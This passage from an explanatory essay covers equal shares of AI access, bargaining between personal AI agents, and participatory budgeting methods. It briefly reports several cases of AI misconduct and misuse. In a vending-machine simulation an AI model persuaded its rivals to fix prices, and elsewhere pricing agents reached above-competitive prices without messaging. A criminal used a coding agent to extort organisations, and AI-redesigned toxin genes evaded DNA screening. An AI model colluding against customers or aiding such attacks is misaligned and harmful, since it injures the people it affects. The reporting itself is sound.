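Those 80 people would have no effect in a vote, but with separate shares, the preferences of the other nearly 8 billion people matter only if they stop all 80.

Bostrom's remedy would be hard to accept because it includes worldwide surveillance close enough to catch a person in the act, and whoever ran it could become a greater danger than the 80. That danger is one argument for spreading AI widely, since nobody with one share in eight billion can dominate the rest.

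Defence is the other. The 80 attackers would face billions of people whose shares could find and repair the weaknesses first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides grow stronger, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. Take a program with 100 flaws, and suppose attackers and defenders, working independently, each find the same fraction of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed:

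| Fraction each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 |
| 50 percent | 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 |
| 90 percent | 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 |
| 99 percent | 100 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 1 |

There is evidence for both views. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them. That would previously have taken a team. The same month, finalists in a cyber-defence contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used automated systems to find 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and to repair 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

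The flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos are also evidence that AI can help defenders, but they don't support equal shares, because restricted access gave the defenders a head start. Repairs protect only the people who install them. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit more than 200,000 computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign the genes for toxins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed many of them. The team helped fix the software before publishing, and the updated software caught 97 percent of the redesigned genes most likely to produce working toxins. It still missed the other 3 percent, and an attacker could look for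 a supplier that didn't screen its orders.

Past attackers' lack of competence offers some reassurance, but a share of a very capable model might supply the skills they lacked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a huge scale and had trained scientists and a great deal of money. Its 1993 anthrax attack harmed nobody because the cult used a harmless strain, and its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people.

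Better defence might reduce each attempt's chance of success from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The yearly risk from the 80 attackers would then fall from 55 percent to about 8 percent, but the cumulative risk over ten years would still be 55 percent. Defence has to keep improving, or the number of people with access to the most dangerous abilities has to stay small. Krier, who would leave most disputes to bargaining between agents, accepts that some dangers can't be priced.

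### Which AI decisions divide

People can decide most everyday uses of AI separately. One person can use their AI hours to learn the piano and another can use theirs to do a tax return, and each can choose the language, tone and opinions of their own agent. Other people may disapprove of these choices but are not otherwise affected by them.

Other decisions can be left to individuals, but with some loss. People will probably spend too little on safety testing and shared data, and too much on competing for jobs, houses and court verdicts. A society might accept these losses to leave people free, especially when the losses are small.

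Some decisions can't be split among individuals, such as whether to build a system that could endanger everyone, how fast to proceed, which dangerous requests every model must refuse, and where one person's sphere of choice ends and another's begins. Leaving these decisions to individuals lets whoever is fastest, least careful or most hostile decide for everyone.

A use of AI can also stop being a private matter as models improve. This happens to help with chemistry when models go from explaining a textbook to guiding a beginner through making a nerve agent, even if the holder's share is no larger than before.

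## Whether personal agents can bargain over shared problems

If Ana's AI agent records what people say in the office, Ben could pay her to switch it off, or she could pay him to put up with it. Deals like this leave the decision with the people it affects, so they could solve many of the problems that separate choices create. People rarely make them because finding everyone affected, agreeing terms and enforcing the agreement usually costs too much. Krier thinks personal agents could nearly eliminate these transaction costs.

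### Coase's argument

The argument goes back to the British economist Ronald Coase and his article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). The usual remedies for factory smoke were to make the owner pay damages, tax the smoke or move the factory. Coase objected that these remedies treat harm as running in one direction. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, stopping the machinery helps the doctor but harms the confectioner. He thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

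One of his examples has a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. Suppose it would earn the rancher $2. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he won't keep the steer, because he would lose $1 on it. If the law doesn't, the farmer can offer him $2.50 not to keep it, and he will accept. The herd has two steers in both cases. If the steer would earn $5, the rancher keeps it in both cases, because $5 is more than he would owe for the damage or the farmer would pay to prevent it. The law determines who pays, but either way the two neighbours reach the result worth most to them jointly.

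This works only if bargaining is free. If drawing up an agreement costs $5, the farmer will put up with the $3 loss. Krier expects agents to do for pennies what costs $10,000 in legal fees today, but in a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he called very cheap negotiation "a big assumption".

### A truck on a residential street

In Krier's main example, a delivery truck wants to drive down a street where a child has asthma. Because of her asthma, her family's agent announces a high price for letting diesel trucks in. The neighbours' agents announce prices too, and the truck's agent compares the total with the cost of another route.

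Suppose 19 households ask for 5 cents each and the child's family asks for $2:

19 × $0.05 + $2 = $2.95

If a detour would cost the company $4, it pays to send the truck through, but if a detour would cost $1.50, it sends the truck another way. A ban on trucks would wrongly force the $4 detour, and having no rule would wrongly let the truck through when a detour cost only $1.50. The agents could also let vehicles through free in an emergency, such as when a neighbour in labour is on her way to hospital. To make sure the company pays, an automated escrow could hold the money until the truck has passed.

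Krier also imagines 10,000 residents living near a factory whose owner wants to emit more pollution. If the extra pollution would cost each resident $50, the total harm is $500,000, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $50. Their agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for all of them. Such a coalition would also help the 1,000 tenants whose landlord wants to raise the rent.

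In both examples, the agents need to know how much the harm matters to each person. The family with the asthmatic child has a reason to ask for more than $2, and the trucking company has a reason to pretend its detour is cheap.

### What each side keeps to itself

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no general solution. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to them but know only the range of values it might have for the other. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no way of bargaining can meet all of these conditions:

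- Both sides are willing to take part, whatever the object is worth to them.
- Nobody outside the deal has to subsidise it.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose the truck's agent has to deal with only one household's agent. The harm to the household and the truck's gain from using the street are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1. Both agents name a price at the same time. If the truck's agent offers at least as much as the household's agent demands, it pays the midpoint of the two prices and the truck drives through.

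Neither agent will name its true figure if it bargains well. When each does the best it can against the other, the household asks for two-thirds of its harm plus 25 cents, and the truck offers two-thirds of its gain plus about 8 cents. With a harm of 40 cents and a gain of 60 cents:

Household asks: ⅔ × 40 + 25 = 52 cents

Truck offers: ⅔ × 60 + 8 = 48 cents

The truck takes the detour, although any payment between 40 and 60 cents would have left both sides better off. The agents agree only when the gain exceeds the harm by at least 25 cents. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case. Faster messages wouldn't help, because neither agent has a reason to tell the truth.

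About 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the deals with the least to gain, so the two sides miss only 16 percent of the total value. A blunt rule might easily waste more of that value.

Later work also found ways around the theorem. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, showed that two sides can reach efficient agreements if they know enough about the total they could gain and can negotiate over many aspects of a deal at once. A trucker and a household could bargain over the hour, the speed and the type of engine as well as the price. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the usual assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much they already have, and found that efficient trade is then often possible.

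Agents might also prove some of what people now only assert. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that agents may offer new ways to overcome unequal information, though it predicts that as they improve, the incentive to keep secrets will become a bigger obstacle than communication. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing anything else. An agent could use one to show that a child has asthma, but not to show how much money her parents would accept, since no medical record contains that information.

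### Why large groups do worse

Private information makes bargaining much harder when thousands of people have to agree. Suppose the factory would gain $80 per resident from its extra pollution. The harm to each resident is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, averaging $50. With 10,000 residents, the factory would gain $800,000 and do about $500,000 of harm, so a deal could make everyone better off.

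If the factory offers everyone its full $80, each resident has an 80 percent chance of accepting. The chance that all of them accept is:

10 residents: 0.8¹⁰ = 11 percent

100 residents: 0.8¹⁰⁰ = about 1 in 5 billion

The factory could instead ask all the residents what the pollution would cost them and pay each what they say. But one answer among 10,000 hardly affects whether the total stays below $800,000, so each resident might as well say $100. If they all do, the coalition demands $1 million and the factory gives up. To get honest answers, the factory would have to pay every resident about as much as it pays the one who suffers most.

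Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that if everyone must agree and people's values are private and unrelated to one another, then under mild conditions the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows, whatever the bargaining procedure. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile. The factory avoids this only if it gains enough to pay every resident the maximum. If it gained $110 per resident, for example, it could offer each of them $100 and nobody would refuse.

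Neighbours often have related losses, for example because they all live downwind. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, studied that case and found a similar constraint when the settlement can't require residents to pay. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), which uses a different standard for choosing a procedure, also found that the chance of providing a public good approaches zero as the group grows.

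Some harms spread too widely for everyone affected to bargain together. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers companies that replace workers with AI, which leaves people with less to spend and reduces other companies' sales. In its analysis, giving every worker an agent to bargain with their employer reduces the excess automation but doesn't end it, because the employer and its workers still ignore the sales that other companies lose. If ten similar companies share the lost sales equally, nine-tenths of the loss falls on companies outside the negotiation. Bargaining among the companies doesn't fully solve the problem either, because each one harms all the others.

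### Holdouts

In another of Krier's examples, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and must find a price that every homeowner nearby will accept. Krier recognises that one of them could be a holdout, someone who refuses a deal in order to get more from it, and name an absurd price. He suggests a voluntary bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes ahead, every owner gets the same price. Krier says owners then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating doesn't get them a larger payment and may prevent the deal.

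Whether he is right depends on how the club sets its price. Suppose five owners would accept $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $60,000, and the developer would pay each of them up to $100,000. If the price has to satisfy everyone, it will be the highest entry, $60,000. But if any owner enters $90,000 instead, each owner gets $90,000. The owners don't know the developer's limit, so they gamble on how much to ask for, as the household did with the truck.

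The club could avoid this by letting the developer name a price first. If the developer offers each owner $50,000, the owners have no reason to lie, but the fifth refuses because their share is worth $60,000 to them, and the deal fails. The club could save the deal by letting four owners bind the fifth, who would then have to accept the $50,000. Krier says members wouldn't surrender their property rights, but an owner whom the others can outvote has surrendered part of those rights. The club either needs everyone's consent, in which case the theorems apply, or takes a collective vote.

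Krier's other remedy is a tax on the price each owner claims, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. An owner who would really accept $500,000 for her house but claims $10 million would pay these amounts each year at a rate of 1 percent:

Honest claim: 1 percent of $500,000 = $5,000

Inflated claim: 1 percent of $10 million = $100,000

This would deter absurd claims, but owners could still gain by exaggerating a little. Adding $1,000 to a claim costs $10 a year in tax and brings in $1,000 more if a buyer appears. If there is a 3 percent chance of a buyer each year, the extra $1,000 is worth $30 a year on average. To make claims honest, the tax rate would have to match the yearly chance of a sale, which differs from house to house. If the rate were too high, owners would claim too little, so full versions of the tax let anyone buy at the owner's stated price.

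The tax avoids the limits set by the theorems only because people can't refuse it. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work showing that people can trade efficiently without a subsidy if the procedure is allowed to leave some of them worse off than they would be without a trade. A pensioner who loves her house and doesn't want to sell would be one of them, because she must pay tax on the full value she places on it or risk losing it. According to the reference page *Myerson & Satterthwaite (1983)*, Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed a tax of this kind in their book *Radical Markets*, which cites the theorem as a reason not to rely on private bargaining.

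A compulsory tax may well be justified, since ordinary property taxes are compulsory too. But a town would have to decide to impose it and set its rate, so homeowners would need a collective decision before their agents could start bargaining.

Krier would also make any group that blocks a building compensate the people who would have benefited from it, such as renters. The agents of those people would then have a reason to exaggerate what they had lost. The rule would change who starts with the right to decide whether a building goes ahead, because homeowners could no longer block one without paying.

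### Who starts with the right

Coase himself wrote that nobody can trade rights until the law has established who holds them. Krier uses noisy parties to illustrate how flexible that initial assignment of rights can be. A city could keep an 11 p.m. curfew but use it only to decide who pays. A neighbour who wanted quiet before 11 would pay the host to stop, while a host who wanted to continue after 11 would pay the neighbour.

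Who holds the right at the start can change the result as well as who pays for it, because people can't offer money they don't have. Suppose Ben would want $100 to accept a truck on his street but can afford only $10 to keep it away, and the trucking company gains $50 from driving through. The truck stays out if Ben has the right to clean air, but comes through if the company has the right to use the street. Neither result leaves room for a further deal, so economists would call both efficient. Krier acknowledges this effect of wealth and adds that people often demand far more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

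Making bargaining very easy also makes it easier to threaten people. Coase noted that his rancher might enlarge the herd just to make the farmer pay more to reduce it. He regarded this as a step before the final deal that wouldn't affect the herd's eventual size. But keeping extra cattle is expensive, while a trucking company's agent could announce plans to use a thousand streets at almost no cost and collect money from residents for staying away. Giving residents the right to clean air would stop this.

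Starting with equal ownership can make bargaining easier. The economists Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with equal stakes can get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem when one of them is to take over the whole. Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of one place at the front of a computing queue. Each secretly names a sum, and whoever names more takes the place and pays half of that sum to the other. Neither knows beforehand whether they will be buying or selling, so neither has a clear reason to exaggerate in one direction, and the place goes to whoever values it more. This doesn't help with factory smoke, because everyone has to breathe the same air.

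Property rights also matter for software agents that learn by trial and error. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes research in which such agents, without property rights, could fail to reach the best joint result because they ignored the harm they did to one another. Suitable payments between them restored a version of Coase's result.

On the podcast Justified Posteriors, the hosts asked Krier whether the right should belong to a colleague who smells bad or to the people nearby. He sided with the colleague, arguing that a smell does no harm, and the hosts disagreed. Krier called such questions "deeply political". He would start with the rights in existing law and change them through democratic politics. Agents could help citizens take part in those decisions, but he accepts that people must make them collectively.

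### Deals with no one to enforce them

A deal that takes a year to complete is harder to protect from a breach than a deal over a truck's five-minute trip. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a person who pays a contractor now for a house that won't be ready for over a year. The paper introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark in which self-interested AI agents negotiate their own contracts, some in formal terms and some in ordinary language. A contract is binding only if somebody can punish a party who breaks it, and Krier says this has to be the state, acting through its courts.

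The state can't easily be a party to such a deal, because no court stands above it to hold either side to the terms. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this point in a 2003 article that asked why there is no "political Coase theorem". Suppose a ruler makes $10 million a year from a monopoly that costs the citizens $30 million a year. They could pay the ruler $20 million a year to end it, and both sides would gain. But if the citizens pay first, the ruler can bring the monopoly back, and if the ruler gives up power first, the citizens can stop paying.

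Krier accepts that this is a difficult problem. He hopes that public records of agents' deals would make it politically damaging for a government to break its word, and that automated audits would expose corruption. These measures might help where voters can remove a government or judges can overrule it. Elsewhere, citizens would have an accurate record of what the ruler took but could not use elections or courts to stop it.

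Krier also leaves catastrophic acts out of the bargaining. A person who wants to release a pathogen isn't seeking payment, and no payment could compensate the victims. Krier wants the state to forbid such acts outright and to limit what agents may agree to. His proposal relies on the state for initial rights, enforcement and protection from violence. He also doesn't want agents to negotiate everything else, and told the podcast that people should keep up habits such as being a good neighbour. He expects agents to begin with small matters like calendars.

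### What economists expect

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree with Krier that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs. They expect agents to make some well-designed procedures practical for the first time. One example is a matching method, known to economists since 1962, that requires participants to rank many options. An agent that knew a person's tastes could rank a thousand jobs for them, which few people would do themselves.

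Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. Companies may make their prices harder to compare, and users' agents may withhold information to get better terms. A platform could supply its own agents and steer users towards whatever benefits the platform. They consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

Two of their observations matter for Krier's coalitions. First, standard theories of bargaining assume that people settle partly because negotiating takes time. An agent doesn't have that reason to hurry and can keep many negotiations going for months, which might also make holding out easier. Second, one person can run many agents under false identities. If the factory pays each resident $50, somebody could invent 1,000 residents and collect $50,000. Preventing this requires a reliable way to check that each agent represents a different person. Possible methods range from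 government identity documents to iris scans.

People's choice of agents can also leave everyone worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an invented example in which two parties negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but also gives the second party more bargaining power:

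| Agents | First party gets | Second party gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both cheap, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Left to themselves, the parties choose cheap models and the second party adds the tool, although both would do better with strong models and no tool. Each saves money by choosing the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second party always gains by adding the tool. If the platform bans the tool, the total rises to 8.47, but the second party gets slightly less than before, so it would oppose the ban unless the first party compensated it.

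### How groups of agents behave in experiments

Experiments with two agents, such as Project Deal, don't show whether larger groups can manage a shared problem. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave groups of five AI agents a simulated lake to fish in for 12 months. The lake held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left doubled each month, so they could catch half of a full lake every month indefinitely. Of the 15 models in the study, even the best sustained its shared resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents that could talk to one another did better, which supports Krier's view that communication matters.

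Models that reason at length before they answer may be less generous. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University reported on a game in which each player could keep 100 points or put them into a shared pool. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally among the players. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while the company's reasoning model o1 contributed 20 percent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But an agent that bargains purely for its user has good reason to act like o1, because a player in a game like this one ends up with more points by keeping its own and still taking a share of the pool.

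Agents can also fail without any conflict of interest. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but they did worse as the number of options grew. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. In Krier's example, a truck's agent with this habit might pay to use the first street it was offered.

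When agents do cooperate, they may do so at other people's expense. In February 2026, the AI testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines. The company had told the models to do whatever it took to make as much money as possible, and Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had earlier found that AI pricing agents could arrive at prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much higher those prices were.

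The sellers in the vending-machine simulation acted together and named one price, as Krier wants the 10,000 residents to do. Residents would coordinate to make a factory pay for harming them, but sellers would do so to overcharge their customers. Competition law forbids companies from fixing prices, so a government that let agents form coalitions freely would have to decide which to treat as cartels.

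## Spending equal budgets together by rule

Bargaining over a common project tends to fail when everyone has to agree. Cities that let residents decide how to spend part of the public budget (participatory budgeting) avoid this by setting a rule in advance for combining people's choices. Under some of these rules, each person gets an equal share of the money, as with full division, but the rule pools the shares of people who want the same thing, so nobody has to find partners, negotiate or hold out for a better price.

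### The method of equal shares

The vast majority of these cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, according to *Participatory Budgeting* (2023). *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) shows how this rule can fail in Circleville, an imaginary city with four districts and $400,000 to spend. Residents vote only for projects in their own district. Northside has the most people, so its projects take the whole budget and the 280,000 residents of the other districts get nothing. The city could give each district its own budget, but then cyclists who want a trail across several districts couldn't combine their votes.

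The alternative that Peters and colleagues propose, now known as the method of equal shares, works in three steps:

1. Each voter gets an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that the voter supports.
2. The method splits the cost of each project equally among its backers. If some of them have too little left, they pay all they have and the others cover the rest.
3. Among the projects that their backers can afford, the method funds the one with the smallest payment per backer. It then repeats the process until no group can afford another project.

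Suppose the ten people with 100 hours each vote on ten medical and ten teaching projects, which cost 100 hours apiece. Six people support all the medical projects and four support all the teaching ones. If the most votes win, all 1,000 hours go to ten medical projects. Under equal shares, these are the payments:

Medical project: 100 ÷ 6 = 16.7 hours from each backer

Teaching project: 100 ÷ 4 = 25 hours from each backer

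The medical projects need fewer hours from each backer, so the method funds them first. After six medical projects, their backers have no hours left. The other four people still have 100 hours each, and those hours fund four teaching projects.

This is the same 600 to 400 result as full division. The method does better than division when people's interests overlap. If all ten also vote for a 100-hour safety test, each contributes 10 hours, whereas a person acting alone would have to use a whole share. But Ana could leave the test off her ballot. The other nine would then contribute 11.1 hours each, and she would benefit from the test and have 10 more hours for medicine. Free riding is therefore still possible, although she can't keep the 10 hours for private use.

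Peters and colleagues prove that the method guarantees minorities some protection. If a group's combined shares would cover a set of projects that all its members support, at least one member must get at least as many projects they voted for as that set contains. In the example, the four have enough for four teaching projects, so at least one of them must get four, and in fact all of them do.

### Projects that cost too much for their backers

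Suppose the four want one 500-hour teaching project instead. They have only 400 hours, so the method skips it and funds six medical projects. If one person switched from medicine to teaching, the five would have 500 hours and the project would be funded. Under a majority vote, the four would need two people to switch.

In real elections the method spends only 45 percent of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Organisers therefore usually raise everyone's share by one unit and run the method again, repeating this until the result would cost more than the whole budget.

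This wouldn't help the four. When shares reach 117 hours, the six can afford a seventh medical project. At 125 hours the four could afford theirs, but the total would be too high:

7 × 100 + 500 = 1,200 hours

The process stops with seven medical projects funded and 300 hours left over. If the organisers then spend those hours on the projects with the most votes, three more medical projects win and the four get nothing, just as under majority rule. The four could avoid this if their project worked in stages of 100 hours. Some projects do, but training a large AI model does not.

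### Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish municipality of Wieliczka used the method in April 2023 to spend 1 million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. A total of 6,586 residents voted, and 30 of the 64 projects on the ballot won. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, compared the outcome with what the same ballots would have produced under the old rule:

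| | Equal shares | Most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who got none of their projects | 18 percent | 28 percent |
| The same, among people who voted for at least two projects | 9 percent | 15 percent |
| Winning projects per voter, among those they voted for | 1.61 | 1.47 |

Four projects that the old rule would have funded lost under equal shares, and the money saved paid for 11 others. The old rule would also have funded nothing in the south of the municipality. The team includes the method's inventors, and people might have voted differently under another rule, but the gains are large enough to take seriously.

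Wieliczka also shows that voters given equal shares may not spend equal amounts. Dividing the budget by the number of voters gives about 151 złoty each, but the organisers raised the share to 313 to use up the money. If everyone had spent 313 złoty, the total would have been over 2 million, but the projects cost 995,079 because many people couldn't spend their whole share on projects they supported. About half of the voters had chosen only one project. People who backed several popular projects could therefore direct twice an equal part of the budget, while 18 percent of voters directed nothing.

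One project that cost 50,000 złoty lost because its backers together had only 49,998 left. They had spent most of their money on other projects they had voted for, especially a popular plan for green areas. Someone who cared mainly about the losing project would have given it a better chance by leaving the popular one off their ballot, as Ana did with the safety test.

Aarau in Switzerland used the method two months later for a budget of 50,000 francs. Each of its 1,800 voters distributed 10 points over at least three projects. With this scoring, a voter who gives a project twice as many points as another backer pays twice as much for it. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that 17 of the 33 projects won and every district got something. Choosing the projects with the most points would have funded only city-wide and central-district projects. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*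 (2025) also found that the method funded more projects in Aarau for the same money and represented a wider range of preferences.

Most of Aarau's winners were cheap for the number of points they got, as one would expect from a rule that favours the smallest payment per backer. The cost per vote can vary widely between projects. In a Paris district's 2019 vote, residents gave 775 votes to a €560,000 sports facility (about €720 a vote) and 670 to a €3,000 school project (less than €5 a vote). Equal shares would fund the school project long before the sports facility, even if each backer of the facility would have benefited far more than each backer of the school project. Voters can express such differences if they score projects instead of simply approving them.

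The method's website lists only one other election under *Election Results*, in the Polish town of Świecie in September 2023, with a budget of 1.07 million złoty.

### Quadratic funding

Equal shares divides a fixed budget. Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed, lets people choose how much to give and adds a subsidy that grows with the number of givers. A project receives:

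Funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

The same 10 hours therefore raise very different amounts:

| Who gives the 10 hours | Project receives | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| One person gives 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Two people give 5 each | 20 | 10 |
| Five people give 2 each | 50 | 40 |
| Ten people give 1 each | 100 | 90 |

The subsidy is meant to offset free riding. In the earlier example of a common project, each hour given returned 0.3 of an hour to each of the ten people, so giving never paid. Suppose now that all ten have given one hour and Ana considers giving a second:

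(9 × √1 + √2)² = 108.5 hours

Her extra hour adds 8.5 hours to the project. Each is worth 0.3 hours to her, so she gets back about 2.5 hours of value for the one she gave. Buterin and colleagues prove that if people pursue only their own benefit, value each project independently and ignore what the subsidy costs them, their contributions fund every project at the level that gives everyone combined the most benefit.

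They also assume that society has already distributed resources fairly, for instance by starting everyone with the same amount. Equal shares of AI time would satisfy that assumption better than dollars do. The square root reduces the advantage of wealth but doesn't remove it, because a person who gives 100 times as much as another still counts 10 times as much.

Buterin and colleagues suggest that the 90 hours of subsidy could come from a philanthropist or a tax on each citizen. If they come from a tax on the ten people, each person gives 1 hour voluntarily and 9 in tax. The voluntary hours then mainly show which projects people want, while the tax supplies most of the work.

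A tax also moves hours from smaller groups to larger ones. Suppose the six give an hour each to medicine and the four give an hour each to teaching:

Medicine: 6² = 36 hours

Teaching: 4² = 16 hours

The subsidy comes to 42 hours, or 4.2 per person. The four contribute 20.8 hours in gifts and tax, and their project receives 16. The six contribute 31.2 hours, and their project, medicine, receives 36. Medicine therefore gets 69 percent of the total, more than its supporters' 60 percent share of the population but less than the 100 percent it would win in a majority vote.

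### False accounts and friends

Under this formula, Ben could open nine extra accounts, give an hour from each of the ten to a "project" he controls, and turn 10 hours into 100.

A smaller subsidy reduces the profit but doesn't remove it. Buterin and colleagues describe a version in which a project gets, for example, 10 percent of the quadratic amount plus 90 percent of what people actually gave. If one person poses as 20 and gives $1 from each account, this is the result:

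0.1 × 20² + 0.9 × 20 = $58

They put it at $40 because their calculation leaves out the second part of their formula. The fraudster gains either way, and they concede that without reasonable control of fraud the scheme "simply cannot get off the ground".

Checking identities doesn't stop ten real friends from doing the same and dividing the proceeds. Buterin and colleagues see some protection in each member's temptation to cheat the others. In their example, 100 people each put in $1,000 under the 10 percent version and receive $10,000 each. Someone who secretly keeps the $1,000 still gets $9,801 and comes out $801 ahead, so the group may fall apart. But this temptation depends on the subsidy being small. With the full subsidy, ten friends who give an hour each get back 10 hours each. If one of them keeps the hour, the project raises 81 hours and each friend's share falls to 8.1, so the one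 who cheated loses 1.9 hours to save one.

### What happened in real funding rounds

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, has used quadratic funding since soon after the method was invented. Companies, foundations and charities supply the subsidy, and users' donations determine how the platform distributes it.

For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds. Six complained that the formula rewarded popularity too much. Well-marketed projects could draw subsidies away from more useful ones.

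The formula assumes that people give only for their own benefit, and Miller and colleagues show that it spends too much on a project when people give to help others. If 19 of Ben's friends each give an hour to something only he will use, and he gives one too, the project gets 400 hours without any fraud. If the total subsidy is fixed, the added hours come from other projects.

Their replacement gives more weight to support from people in different social groups. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it treated people who gave to the same project as a group. Managers chose the new formula, alone or mixed with the old one, in 32 of the next 38 rounds. All eight interviewees thought it distributed money better, though Miller and colleagues designed it themselves and Weyl also helped invent the original. One volunteer objected that it penalises people who independently conclude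 that the same projects are good. Equal budgets also no longer have equal influence, because one person's hour can raise less than another's depending on who else gave.

Donors have been harder to attract. Luz (2025), in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, gives figures for three successive Gitcoin rounds, and EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) describes a later round for the security of Ethereum, a blockchain network whose currency is ether:

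| Round | Subsidy | Donations | Donors | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | 28,190 | 496 |
| April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | 235 |
| October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | 64 |
| April–May 2026 (security) | 637 ether | over $315,000 | 3,934 | 134 |

The shorter list of projects and a move to another platform caused part of the fall in 2025, though Luz also mentions donor fatigue. In October 2025 donors supplied 11 percent of the money that projects received, so they were mostly directing the sponsor's funds.

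The 2026 round drew more donors but openly abandoned equal weighting. In calculating the subsidy, the organisers gave donors with a security-expert badge four times the weight of other donors. EtherWorld, a media partner of the organiser, presents this as a sensible use of expertise, and for a technical subject it may be. Gitcoin has also turned to experts. In late 2025 it set aside $550,000 for developer tools and infrastructure but distributed only $200,000 of it by quadratic funding, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The rest was to be distributed by a new method that relies on specialists.

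### The Nash product rule

Quadratic funding needs a subsidy to add to people's contributions. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, study a rule that works without one. Each person says how much every project is worth to them per unit of money, and the rule divides the money among projects to maximize the product of everyone's benefits. If people contribute different amounts, the benefits of those who give more count more.

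Multiplying prevents the rule from ignoring anyone, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. For the ten people, let *x* be the hours that go to medicine:

Sum of benefits: 6*x* + 4(1,000 − *x*), largest when *x* = 1,000

Product of benefits: *x*⁶ × (1,000 − *x*)⁴, largest when *x* = 600

The Nash product rule also produces compromises that people acting separately would miss. Suppose Ana would accept a maths tutor or a shared library, and Ben would accept a music tutor or the library. If each has 100 hours and splits them evenly between their two options, each sees 150 hours go to something they want. The rule puts all 200 hours into the library, so each sees 200.

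Brandl and colleagues prove that when a person contributes an extra hour, the projects acceptable to that person receive at least one more hour in total. If one of the four teaching supporters stays out, the rule divides the remaining 900 hours into 600 for medicine and 300 for teaching. If she joins, teaching gets 400. Under a majority vote, her 100 hours would have gone to medicine.

"Acceptable" is a weak word, however. Suppose each hour on the library is worth 2 to Ana and each hour on the maths tutor is worth 3, while Ben now cares only about the library, at 1 an hour. These are the results if they spend separately, with Ana's hours going to the tutor and Ben's to the library, and if the rule decides:

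| | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
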